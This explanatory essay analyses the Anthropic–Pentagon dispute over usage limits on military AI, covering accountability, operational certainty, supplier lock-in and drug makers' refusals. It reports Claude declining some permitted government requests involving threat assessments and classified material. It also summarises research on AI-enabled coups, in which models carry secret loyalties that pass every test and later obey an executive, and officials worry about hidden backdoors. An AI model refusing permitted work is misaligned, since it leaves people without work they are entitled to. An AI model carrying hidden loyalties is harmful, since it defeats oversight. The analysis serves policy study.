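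Soldiers are harder to replace, since no machine can yet do most of what an infantry unit does. The second premise also depends on the AI obeying. A developer could train a model to refuse unlawful orders, and every copy would refuse them, whereas an army always contains some soldiers who will obey. But the government could insist on a version without those refusals.

### The research on AI-enabled coups

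In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar applied the same reasoning to seizing a whole country. Their paper, published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, assumes AI much more capable than that of 2025. Such AI would be better than top human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and able to control robots that replace soldiers.

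They described several ways such AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a democracy. A leader could staff the army or the civil service with systems that obey only that leader. A developer's chief executive could build a secret loyalty into models, so that they pass every test and later follow the executive's orders. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to outmaneuver everyone else. In one scenario, officials train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. The robots then carry out some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

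The researchers advised developers to write rules against helping with coups into their government contracts and into the documents that specify how a model should behave. They said models should follow the law and refuse to help anyone bypass a developer's security or plant a secret loyalty in another model. They also said a company's security should hold against its own executives, since they might be the plotters. They recommended that several people review the code used in development, and that outside auditors be able to examine the training data and the model's internal workings.

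They advised governments to require these measures by law and through procurement, and to strengthen their oversight of developers. They also advised governments to keep their AI out of party politics, buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and make sure that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. The researchers opposed merging AI development into a single national project unless that was necessary to reduce other dangers.

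Forethought also wanted contracts to give both parties bargaining power, "especially the power to veto particularly dangerous projects or deployments." Hegseth objected to suppliers holding any veto, but Forethought's proposed veto would apply to a whole project or deployment and would not let a supplier interrupt a military operation.

Someone persuaded by this research would probably set a different limit on weapons than Anthropic does. Anthropic's clause requires a person to decide on each attack, so one loyal officer could satisfy it while approving a thousand attacks a day. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) concludes that keeping a person in the "kill chain," the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike, only "partly" answers the concern about democracy. The researchers tentatively suggested barring autonomous weapons from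 firing on a country's own citizens and dividing command of them among many officers. These rules could allow an autonomous weapon abroad that Anthropic's clause would forbid.

### Whether refusals have worked

The historical evidence for the first premise is mixed. In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army replaced and imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the order. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland offered to excuse his men from shooting the Jews of Józefów. According to the historian Christopher Browning, about a dozen of nearly 500 men immediately accepted the offer. The battalion killed about 1,500 people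 that day.

Forethought also cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, because the plotters could prevent the rest of the army from intervening. So even a coup that depends on human soldiers may need only a small minority of them to cooperate.

Refusal seems to work best when many people refuse together or when the person refusing is hard to replace. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 violent and nonviolent resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that defections by security forces made success more likely. Some of those defections probably resulted from the campaigns' success, since soldiers also desert governments they expect to fall.

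However, the recorded cases may understate the value of refusal. A leader who expects soldiers to disobey may never give the order, which leaves historians no refusal to record. Replacing the soldiers would remove that deterrent even if open refusals had rarely succeeded.

### Whether a company is the right check

People who accept the danger can still think courts and legislatures should deal with it. In *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, minutes before Hegseth's deadline. Toh said the dispute showed "the limits of leaning on a company" to enforce legal restrictions on the Department. He wanted Congress to decide how much human judgment the use of force requires. So far, he said, Congress had required the Department to report when it waived its own safeguards for autonomous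 weapons.

Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations asked how Anthropic would notice mass surveillance, since Claude might be running legally inside license-plate readers or commercial data brokers' software. She hoped that companies opposed to surveillance would support stronger privacy laws, but noted that such laws would also restrict how AI companies get their data.

In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen likewise argued that contracts cannot replace rules made by public institutions. She objected that OpenAI had negotiated its safeguards behind closed doors, under time pressure and without congressional oversight. A law would bind every supplier and every agency, and citizens could read it.

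Amodei agrees with much of this. In his essay he called for legislation to protect civil liberties, and perhaps a constitutional amendment. He thought the government could probably record every public conversation without violating the Constitution, and that AI could then use the recordings to work out most citizens' loyalties. He also suggested that branches other than the executive might oversee the use of powerful AI. On this view, a company's limits are useful until Congress acts, and critics of those limits have to say what should protect people in the meantime.

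Courts can order the government to stop, which no supplier can do, but they are slow. Anthropic received its designation in March, won in one court in August and lost in another in September. On November 18 the government was still opposing a rehearing of the second case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Both courts were judging how the government had treated Anthropic, so neither had to decide whether the surveillance that Amodei described would be lawful.

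### When the company is the danger

The coup researchers named the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, along with heads of state and military officials. Amodei also ranked AI companies fourth among the dangers, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centers. He wrote that companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure but could use their products to manipulate huge numbers of users.

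Letting developers refuse some uses of their models could be worse than having no such check if it gave them power they would otherwise lack. But their power to plant a secret loyalty in a model comes from training it. OpenAI, Google and xAI have that power even though they accepted "all lawful uses," and deleting Anthropic's red lines would not have reduced it. Independent audits and a choice of suppliers would reduce this power.

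A contract clause gives a company much less power, since it only lets the company withhold a product from a particular use. The company could still abuse that power by threatening to cut off a model unless the government dropped an antitrust case, or by enforcing a vague clause against one party's administration but not the other's. Narrow clauses, published in advance, would make such abuse harder, and a rival supplier would weaken the threat of a cutoff.

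A company may also be too close to the government to check it. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records that show "an intimate relationship" between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's founders wrote in the company's share prospectus that it sells AI to governments to build "technological state capacity," including for intelligence collection. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that critics accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract. Anthropic's refusal in February is more striking because these ties give it a motive to yield, but that refusal does not show that it would refuse again.

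### How durable company policies are

OpenAI's usage policy once banned activities with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On January 10, 2024, the company removed "military and warfare" but kept a ban on using its service to harm people or to develop or use weapons. OpenAI first explained that it wanted clearer, more general rules. It then added that some national security work fitted its mission, such as helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, secure open-source software. A little over two years after the change, it agreed to let its models be used for "all lawful purposes."

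In its 2018 principles, Google listed four kinds of AI application it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. On February 4, 2025, Google deleted the list and promised instead to use human oversight and to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

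Anthropic's change concerned its own development work. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, the day Amodei met Hegseth. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

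In the same week, Anthropic accepted that a pause is pointless if rivals continue and that it should refuse two uses even though rivals would allow them. These positions are compatible if the red lines are meant to avoid complicity, because a developer can avoid contributing to a wrong even when someone else commits it. But if the red lines are meant to protect citizens, Kaplan's reasoning about a pause implies that they are also pointless if rivals allow the same uses.

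These reversals show how easily a company can drop a limit that exists only in its own policy. OpenAI and Google gave up their limits without an ultimatum like Hegseth's. Forethought points out that laws are harder to establish and remove than company policies. It expected contract terms to hold better than policies because a government cannot rewrite them alone. Hegseth could not change Anthropic's terms, but he could buy from other companies and punish Anthropic.

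Anthropic has held its two limits under much more pressure. In its November prospectus, it still described them as company policy and acknowledged that they had cost it revenue. Freedom Bunker quotes the policy as now barring "mass surveillance, including mass domestic surveillance," which seems to protect foreigners as well as Americans.

OpenAI also moved back toward firmer limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's July principles, which said its defense contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The clause OpenAI published in February applied only where existing rules already required human control. OpenAI added in July that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone."

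### When another developer agrees

The third premise, that few developers can supply capable AI, does not by itself give any one of them much power. Hegseth told Anthropic that none of his other vendors had ever raised the same concerns. By May 1, xAI, Google and six other companies had agreed to supply AI for classified systems, according to Harris and Cho.

A government that relies on human staff needs thousands of people to cooperate, and it loses half its capacity if half of them refuse. One that relies on software needs only one willing supplier. Suppose eight developers could each do the job, and each had a 90% chance of refusing, independently of the others. All eight would refuse only 43% of the time. If each had a 50% chance, all eight would refuse about 0.4% of the time. Real developers' decisions wouldn't be independent, because a prominent refusal might encourage others to refuse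 and a prominent punishment might make them give in.

Even so, a refusal that cannot stop a use may have other effects. Anthropic's had several.

| Effect | What the refusal achieved | What it did not achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The Department needed more than seven months to remove Claude | OpenAI agreed to supply classified networks within hours |
| Publicity | The purchase of Americans' data became a public issue, and OpenAI added a clause about it within days | In June, Trump strengthened the Department's position in NSPM-11 |
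| Cost | The Department gave up a model that its officials had praised above all others | Rivals can close the gap, and Anthropic paid heavily too |
| Precedent | A developer showed that it could refuse the Pentagon and keep growing | Other developers saw the government punish a supplier for its terms |

The costs to Anthropic were large but bearable. It claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. But on November 19 it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing to date. Harris and Cho found that the government's actions had made contractors cautious about Claude, while public use surged. A smaller company, or one that sold mainly to the military, might not have survived.

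The precedent may discourage other developers more than it encourages them. Steptoe explained that the D.C. Circuit did not require the government to show that Anthropic had acted maliciously. Good intentions may therefore not protect the next developer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that "the government only had to win once." Contractors that rely on Claude also face legal risk unless Anthropic wins its appeal.

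Refusing can also remove the supplier that was most willing to object. In Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael says the Department does not use Claude for "war activities." Anthropic's red lines therefore no longer restrain that work, and the remaining developers are ones whose terms the Department accepted. It is not publicly known whether the Department has used any of their models for the two disputed purposes, though it says it has no interest in doing so.

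The coup researchers advise governments to buy AI from several independent suppliers. This would protect a government and its citizens from a company that had planted a secret loyalty in its models, but it would also make each supplier easier to replace, so one company's refusal would count for less. To address this, the researchers propose that governments require the same safeguards of all developers. If a government will not do that, the developers could all insist on the same clauses themselves. That would make them a much stronger check on the state, but it would also let a few companies decide what the country's military could do with AI.

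## Democratic accountability and military command

Hegseth objected to company executives having any such power, even through a single contract. He wrote in a February 27 post that the President and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the Department obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution."

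The Department's officials argued that a company has no authority to restrict lawful uses of force. They also argued that commanders cannot depend on a tool that might refuse a lawful task. These arguments are easy to confuse, but someone could accept either one and reject the other.

### Who answers to voters

The argument from accountability is that in a democracy, officials who answer to voters decide how the country uses lawful force. A binding limit gives part of that decision to a company that does not answer to voters, so the company should not set the limit, even if the limit is wise.

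Voters who dislike a president's use of drones can vote against the president's party or press Congress to cut funding, but nobody outside Anthropic has similar power over its CEO, Dario Amodei. *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Michael accused Amodei of having a "God complex" and warned that no private company should dictate the military's options. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that after an early court ruling for the government, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the President and the Department, "not a tech company."

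Having better judgment than the government would not give an AI company the authority to set binding limits on lawful military use of its models. Generals usually know more about war than presidents do, yet civilian control requires them to carry out lawful policies that they think are mistaken. Rasmussen and Kwan (2026), in *Who Checks the President?*, argue that elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public should check contentious policies, and that the military should not. They were writing about officers, but if a general with thirty years' service may not overrule a lawful policy, a software executive seems to have even less claim to do so.

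People who like Anthropic's red lines might object to those of other developers. If one company can rule out domestic surveillance, another can rule out any help with the defense of Taiwan, and a third can refuse to support peacekeeping.

Some technology executives took this position long before the dispute. In 2019, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argued in the Washington Post that technology executives should not be making policy. The same year, Microsoft employees objected to a contract to supply the Army with headsets, and chief executive Satya Nadella answered that the company would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies." Both companies make money from the Department, but an executive with no defense contracts could make the same argument.

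The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government when the D.C. Circuit considered the case. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, summarized its position in a statement on the California ruling, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations." He thinks those most accountable to the American people should set the terms of war, rather than "profit-seeking corporations."

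The institute argued again in November against a rehearing, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose, according to Foretek (2026) in Law360. Those statements can support either side. The maker of a dangerous technology has reason to be careful about who uses it and how, but the more dangerous the technology is, the odder it seems for a private company to decide those questions.

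### Elected officials and the contract

Accountable officials had accepted Anthropic's red lines. The Department used Claude Gov under a usage policy that contained them, gave Anthropic a security clearance, and could have stopped buying at any time. Governments often agree to limits in contracts, and voters can judge those decisions. Congress has also mostly left the Department to bargain for what it needs, so a supplier that bargains is using a freedom that elected legislators left it.

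A defender of the Department can reply that officials who accept a limit in peacetime should not bind officials fighting a war. The earlier officials may also have had little idea in 2024 or 2025 how important these models would become. That is a good reason for the Department to seek new terms, as it did, but it does not make the old terms illegitimate.

Another objection is that voters cannot hold officials to account for what they never learn about. Officials ran the bulk collection of phone records for years under a secret interpretation of the law, while Anthropic published its red lines for anyone to criticize. But weak oversight of the government does not give a company the government's authority. It justifies strengthening the oversight and, at most, tolerating private limits in the meantime.

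The Department also weakened its own argument from accountability. Semafor's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* reports that defense officials called the two exceptions unnecessary because the uses were already illegal. If so, the exceptions took no lawful decision away from anyone, and the argument applies only to limits on lawful uses.

### What a commander needs to know in advance

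The argument from operational certainty is that commanders planning a mission must know their tools will do the tasks assigned to them, because there may be no time to find a substitute. If a supplier builds its own policy into a tool, the tool may refuse a task for reasons unrelated to the enemy or the weather, and the commander cannot measure that risk. The argument concludes that the Department should use only tools that will perform every lawful task.

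A developer's limits can also harm permitted work. An officer who has heard that a model refuses some military work may hesitate to rely on it for permitted tasks, or may assign a second team to check that it has complied. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative commentary that sides with the Department, stresses that Anthropic's openly stated limits could cause this uncertainty without any secret sabotage. It also describes refusals in the appeals court's record, where Claude had declined some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. Anthropic later resolved those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

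Michael extended the argument to military contractors. He said on a podcast that he did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with a model that had a "policy bias," but that Boeing was welcome to use it for commercial jets, Semafor reported.

The D.C. Circuit accepted the Department's concern in September, writing that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage," according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. It also said the Department reasonably feared losing functions that it "deems contractually authorized and necessary," as quoted in the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On that view, the main danger is in tasks that the Department thinks the contract allows but Anthropic might think it forbids.

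As a general rule, though, the demand that a tool perform every lawful task is too strong. Helicopters cannot fly in some storms, and commanders plan around that. Commanders need to know which tasks a tool will perform. They can plan better around a clear prohibition published a year ahead than around a model offered for "all lawful uses" that then fails unpredictably. The argument is therefore strongest against hidden refusals and vague clauses.

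Anthropic's weapons clause left some cases unclear. Since 1980 the Navy has used a gun called Phalanx that can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. If the Department wanted Claude to help a similar system choose which missiles to intercept first, the phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" might not cover the task, because missiles carry no crew. A cautious officer would want an answer before a war started. The parties could settle the question by writing an exception for defense against missiles and drones.

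Some retired military leaders did not think the Department's concern justified its response. Retired Air Force, Army and Navy leaders and the former CIA director Michael Hayden signed a letter criticizing the designation, according to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). They called penalizing a company for keeping these safeguards "a category error." They were objecting to the penalty, so some of them may still have wanted Claude without the red lines.

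### What Michael put in the memorandum

Michael's memorandum of March 2 is the fullest statement of the evidence that the Department had when it acted. He wrote that Anthropic had turned from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable threat, and he gave four reasons why the risk had grown:

1. Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the Department "beyond what is in the law."
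2. It asserted in the negotiations that it should have "an approval role in the operational decision chain."
3. It used the talks for its own public relations and became increasingly hostile in the press.
4. Its leaders questioned the use of their technology during active military operations.

The complaint about terms is the accountability argument again. Anthropic answered that the terms were not new, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that they had been in place for two years.

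Both sides had been talking to the press. One news story quoted Hegseth as saying that the Department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." The complaint about the press is also hard to reconcile with the argument from accountability. Voters can hold officials responsible for a policy on autonomous weapons only if they know it is disputed, and Amodei's public statement was one way they learned of the dispute.

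Michael also warned that Claude might "drift," or degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic answered that a deployed model does not change, and told the D.C. Circuit in April that it had no "kill switch" (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). That did not resolve the concern about future versions. Sharon Swingle, a government lawyer, told the appeals judges in May that the software might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

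The government eventually told the California court that this risk existed whatever the contract said. The court took that as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the Department's terms on February 27. In that form, the argument from certainty is about whether the Department trusts the people who train the model, rather than about usage boundaries. The Department has to make the same judgment about every other supplier.

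### The meeting of December 4

Michael did not say in his memorandum when Anthropic had asked for an approval role. In his March 24 declaration, he traced the claim to the December 4 meeting and to the remark about calling Anthropic for exceptions that he said was made there. Semafor described an early December meeting between Amodei and Michael as tense.

Anthropic denied asking for such a role. Amodei had written on February 26 that the company had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit its technology's use "in an ad hoc manner." The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

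Only the people in the room know what anyone said, but both sides may have described the same conversation. If Michael asked what would happen in an emergency, an Anthropic executive might have said that the Department could always call. The executive could have meant to offer flexibility, while Michael imagined an officer on hold during a missile attack.

If that is roughly what happened, it gives suppliers an odd incentive to refuse every exception. A supplier that offers to consider exceptions is more accommodating, but it looks more like the holder of a veto because it acquires a role in live decisions, while one that refuses them all is only setting the terms of a sale.

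To avoid delays, a contract could let a commander set the limit aside in a defined emergency and tell the company afterwards, much as the War Powers Resolution requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Anthropic could then object or end the contract, but it would have to trust the Department not to declare emergencies without good reason.

### The questions about Venezuela

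The memorandum's fourth reason concerned a sensitive overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself put media reports into the court record that identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January.

According to Michael, the Anthropic executive who asked a software vendor about the operation had questioned whether it was proper to use Claude in it. The documents behind the designation do not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the work, that the work was legal, or that it was moral.

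Anthropic's answer, which Amodei gave the Department before the designation, was that it had no objection to the use.

Michael had also written that the existing contract "clearly" permitted the use, so the episode is weak evidence about the red lines. Yet according to MeriTalk, the D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether the contract barred it. If Anthropic's people were unsure what their own limits covered, an officer could reasonably worry about what they would say next time. One question from one executive does little to support that worry, particularly since Amodei had answered it. Suppliers often ask how customers use their products, and a good aircraft maker would. But the military had reason to be alarmed if a company's staff were discussing whether a secret operation should have happened.

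### Refusing a sale and vetoing an operation

Swingle told the appeals court that Anthropic was effectively demanding "an operational veto." Whether that description is accurate depends on what an officer knows beforehand and what the officer can do without the supplier.

| What the supplier does | What the officer knows beforehand | What the supplier can do during an operation |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to sell | The tool is unavailable | Nothing |
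| Sells with a fixed limit and has no access | Which uses the contract rules out, if the wording is clear | Nothing, though it may cancel later |
| Grants exceptions on request | Only that the answer might be no | Delay or refuse a particular action |
| Runs the service itself | What the supplier has promised | Block a request or cut off the service |

Anthropic's description of its position matches the second row, and Michael's description of Anthropic's position matches the third. The difference between those rows is the one Amodei drew between "high-level usage areas" and operational decisions.

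In September 2022, Ukraine asked SpaceX to switch on its Starlink internet service around Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet. Elon Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He may have been right about the risk of escalation, but a private executive had decided whether a particular attack could go ahead as planned.

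OpenAI is also closer to the last row than Anthropic was, because it runs its model in its own cloud behind its own filters. The Department accepted that arrangement, and can answer that OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" and so promised not to use its technical power against a lawful use. Still, if the concern is what a supplier could do during an operation, OpenAI could do more than Anthropic.

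Thayer would object that the second row already goes too far, since he thinks a company should sell without conditions or not at all. But a fixed limit leaves an officer no worse off than a refusal to sell. For the two forbidden uses, the Department is where it would be without Claude, and it can use Claude for everything else. The exception is when buying Claude led the Department to neglect alternatives. This is the problem of lock-in, or dependence on a supplier that is costly or slow to replace.

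### Limits the military already lives with

Weapons makers restrict the military too, usually to protect their revenue. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the services lacked much of the technical data they needed to maintain the F-35 fighter themselves and relied heavily on contractors. In the New York Times in 2019, Marine captain Elle Ekman described Marines who could not repair a generator during an exercise without voiding its warranty, and others in Japan who shipped engines back to the United States because the contract reserved the repairs for the manufacturer.

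Software companies go further and restrict the purposes their products can be used for. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit from some cloud and AI services, after The Guardian reported that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It thus withheld technology from the military of an elected government, though not the U.S. government.

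National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that an online service can cut off a customer who does not pay, and that any developer who sends out updates can change how a program behaves. If the power to interrupt or alter a product made a supplier unacceptable, the Department would have to stop using most commercial software. The Department could reply that it controls whether it pays its bills but not what Anthropic's leaders consider wrong.

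These examples affect the two arguments differently. The supplier's motive does not matter to the argument from operational certainty. A fighter that cannot fly because only a contractor may repair it is as useless as one whose software blocks a mission, and the first case is probably more common. Hegseth saw this as a problem, and in April 2025 he told the Army to seek repair rights in its contracts. He treated it as a matter for negotiation and did not call the manufacturers a threat to national security.

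The supplier's motive matters more for accountability. Lockheed Martin's control of repair data makes a war more expensive, but the company does not judge which lawful missions should use its aircraft. Anthropic's limits rest partly on that kind of judgment. The repair cases therefore show that the military can function with suppliers who constrain it, but not that suppliers should have a say in policy.

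### When replacing the supplier takes months

Claude was the only frontier model cleared for classified networks from late 2024 until the Department's deals with OpenAI and xAI in early 2026, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress’ Job*. In *Anthropic and the Department of War*, the blogger thezvi (2026) claimed that Maven relied exclusively on Claude and could not function without it. Removing Claude took longer than the 180 days the Department had allowed.

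Lock-in strengthens both of the Department's arguments. Suppose a new threat appears on the first day of a war, and the contract forbids the lawful response. The Department may be free to change suppliers, but if that takes 180 days, the old supplier has in effect blocked the response for six months. The same condition that hardly burdened the buyer at signing has become close to a veto.

Anthropic's side can reply that the delay matters only if the Department needs one of the two forbidden uses, and the Department said it had no interest in either. Amodei also offered to keep supplying Claude, so the military did not have to lose the permitted uses. Some of the burden came from the Department's decision to remove Claude everywhere. According to the National Law Review, the D.C. Circuit credited the Department's choice of a "clean break" over a slower review of each system. But a review might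 have left Claude in place for work that neither red line covered.

Customers can also protect themselves by using more than one supplier. O'Brien and Toropin reported that Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from dropping Claude because it did not depend on a single supplier of language models for any part of its work. The Department could have required its contractors to keep a second model tested and ready. That costs money, and it would have been harder in 2025 than it is now, because the Department's classified networks then had no second frontier model.

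In 2022 the Swiss government refused to let Germany send Ukraine Swiss-made shells for anti-aircraft guns, which Germany had bought under a ban on passing them to countries at war. The German manufacturer Rheinmetall won a contract to make its own shells in February 2023 and delivered the first batch that September. The limit came from a government, not a company, but any large buyer could do as Germany did and find another source, though for Germany this meant a long delay during a war.

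### If every developer refused

The reply that the Department can buy elsewhere fails if every supplier sets the same limits. Suppose OpenAI, Google, xAI and every other leading American developer adopted Anthropic's two red lines, and China fielded drones that chose their own targets faster than any person could approve. If the President and most of Congress wanted to match those drones and the developers refused, American soldiers would die who might otherwise have lived.

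The argument from accountability is strongest when every capable developer refuses the same military use. Each company is only declining a sale, but together they decide what weapons the country has. The public lives with the consequences of a policy it did not choose, and it cannot vote the executives out. Freedom of contract is a weak defense of these refusals, because the government has no other supplier.

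The state would still have other options. Target recognition on a drone usually relies on specialized software that defense companies can build without a frontier language model, so the refusal might delay autonomous weapons less than it appears. The Department could also retrain an open-weight model, which might be enough for surveillance, because matching purchased location records to names does not require the most capable model. In that case the companies would have less power than proponents of the accountability argument assume, and the red lines would protect citizens less than they seem to.

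If no substitute for frontier models would work, Congress could require developers by law to supply them, or fund a government laboratory. As long as Congress has those options, developers can delay the policy but not defeat it. Britain's unelected House of Lords has a similar power, since it can hold up most bills for about a year before it has to give way. Many people in Britain find the delay useful and others consider it an affront to democracy, but few would say it makes the country a dictatorship of the Lords. How much harm a delay does depends on the use. A plan to profile Americans from purchased data could wait a year while legislators debated it, but a defense against a new weapon might not be able to.

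How the developers came to agree would matter. If each had tested its own model and found it unfit to choose targets, their agreement would be strong evidence that the technology wasn't ready for that use, and an official who ignored it would have a lot to explain to voters. If they had settled the terms together, they would look like a cartel making defense policy and might be breaking antitrust law. In practice the two cases would be hard to tell apart, because the companies hire from the same small group of people and watch one another closely.

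Developers could also write a clause that ends if Congress expressly authorizes the forbidden use. Elected legislators could then remove the limit by public vote, but a president could not remove it by memorandum. This would answer most of the accountability argument, and it fits Amodei's complaint that the law has not caught up with AI. It would not satisfy Hegseth, who wanted existing law to be enough, or help a commander who needed the capability before Congress could act.

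A developer that thought autonomous killing was always wrong could not sign such a clause either. It would be claiming a right to refuse Congress as well as the Pentagon. Democracies often grant that right to individual objectors, partly because the army can manage without one person. An entire industry that controls something the country cannot get elsewhere has a much weaker claim to it.

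## Drug makers and other sellers that refused certain uses

Drug makers in the United States have already refused to let governments use their products for a lawful purpose, executions. *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* (Dyer, 2016) reports that by May 2016, all 25 companies with federal approval to make drugs suitable for lethal injection had publicly opposed that use. At the time, 31 states allowed the death penalty, and the Supreme Court had upheld lethal injection. Many of those states found ways to continue executions. The first companies refused about fifteen years before the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, so there has been time to see the effects of their refusals.

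### Hospira and Lundbeck

In 1977 a medical examiner, Jay Chapman, proposed using three drugs in succession for executions, according to *The Surprising Cause of Increasingly Horrific Executions* (Boynton, 2025). The first makes the prisoner unconscious, the second paralyzes the muscles and the third stops the heart. For decades the first drug was usually sodium thiopental, an anesthetic. By 2009 only one American company, Hospira, made it, and that year the company began having manufacturing problems. Hospira planned to restart production at a plant in Italy, but the Italian authorities said they would not allow exports that might be used in an execution, according to *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (Correctional News, 2011).

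Hospira said that Italy wanted it to "control the product all the way to the ultimate end user," according to DrBicuspid's *Politics prompt permanent end to U.S. Pentothal production* (2011), so a promise from the buyers would not have been enough. Hospira concluded that it could not keep the drug out of prisons, and on January 21, 2011, it stopped making thiopental for anyone, so surgical patients lost it too. Anesthesiologists protested. They used newer drugs in most operations, but their professional society still considered thiopental a first-line anesthetic in many cases, according to AORN's *Anesthesiologists "Extremely Troubled" by Sodium Thiopental Shortage*.

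Arizona and California sought foreign suppliers, and Nebraska bought thiopental from India, according to the Death Penalty Information Center, a nonprofit that tracks executions. Arizona bought its supply from a wholesaler that shared premises with a London driving school. European governments then moved to stop these exports. Britain restricted thiopental exports in November 2010. The German drug industry agreed to the German health minister's request to block them soon after Hospira's announcement, according to Stafford. At the end of 2011 the European Union began to require official permission to export thiopental, pentobarbital and similar drugs, and told national authorities to refuse it where they suspected the drugs were meant for executions.

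Foreign governments were therefore partly responsible for the drug makers' refusal. Gibson and Lain (2015) argue that international norms against the death penalty constrained American executions through the market, whether or not American law formally recognized those norms. Anyone who objects to unelected executives limiting what an elected government may do has at least as much reason to object to Italian officials doing so.

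Oklahoma replaced thiopental with pentobarbital, and other states followed. The Danish company Lundbeck sold pentobarbital, under the name Nembutal, to treat severe epileptic seizures. It did not want to take the drug away from patients, as Hospira had done with thiopental. Lundbeck wrote to prisons in 11 states demanding that they stop using pentobarbital in executions. None replied, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Sole Provider of New Drug for U.S. Executions Faces Ethical Dilemma*. In July 2011 Lundbeck decided to control who could buy the drug.

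### How a distribution control works

Drug makers normally sell to wholesalers, which sell to hospitals and pharmacies, and a prison may be able to buy a drug from any of them. A distribution control closes as many of these routes as possible.

Lundbeck replaced its distributors with one, Cardinal Health, which shipped directly to medical facilities. Each facility had to sign a document promising not to use the drug for executions or resell it for that purpose, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Bioscience Technology's *Danes restrict use of death penalty drug* (2011) reports that Lundbeck approved each order and that its chief executive, Ulf Wiinberg, said it would take action against any distributor that broke the agreement. When Lundbeck sold its rights to the drug to the American company Akorn that December, Akorn promised in writing not to sell it for executions.

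Pfizer (2016) adopted a similar system for seven products, selling them only to selected wholesalers, and said it would monitor compliance. It had acquired several of the drugs by buying Hospira the year before.

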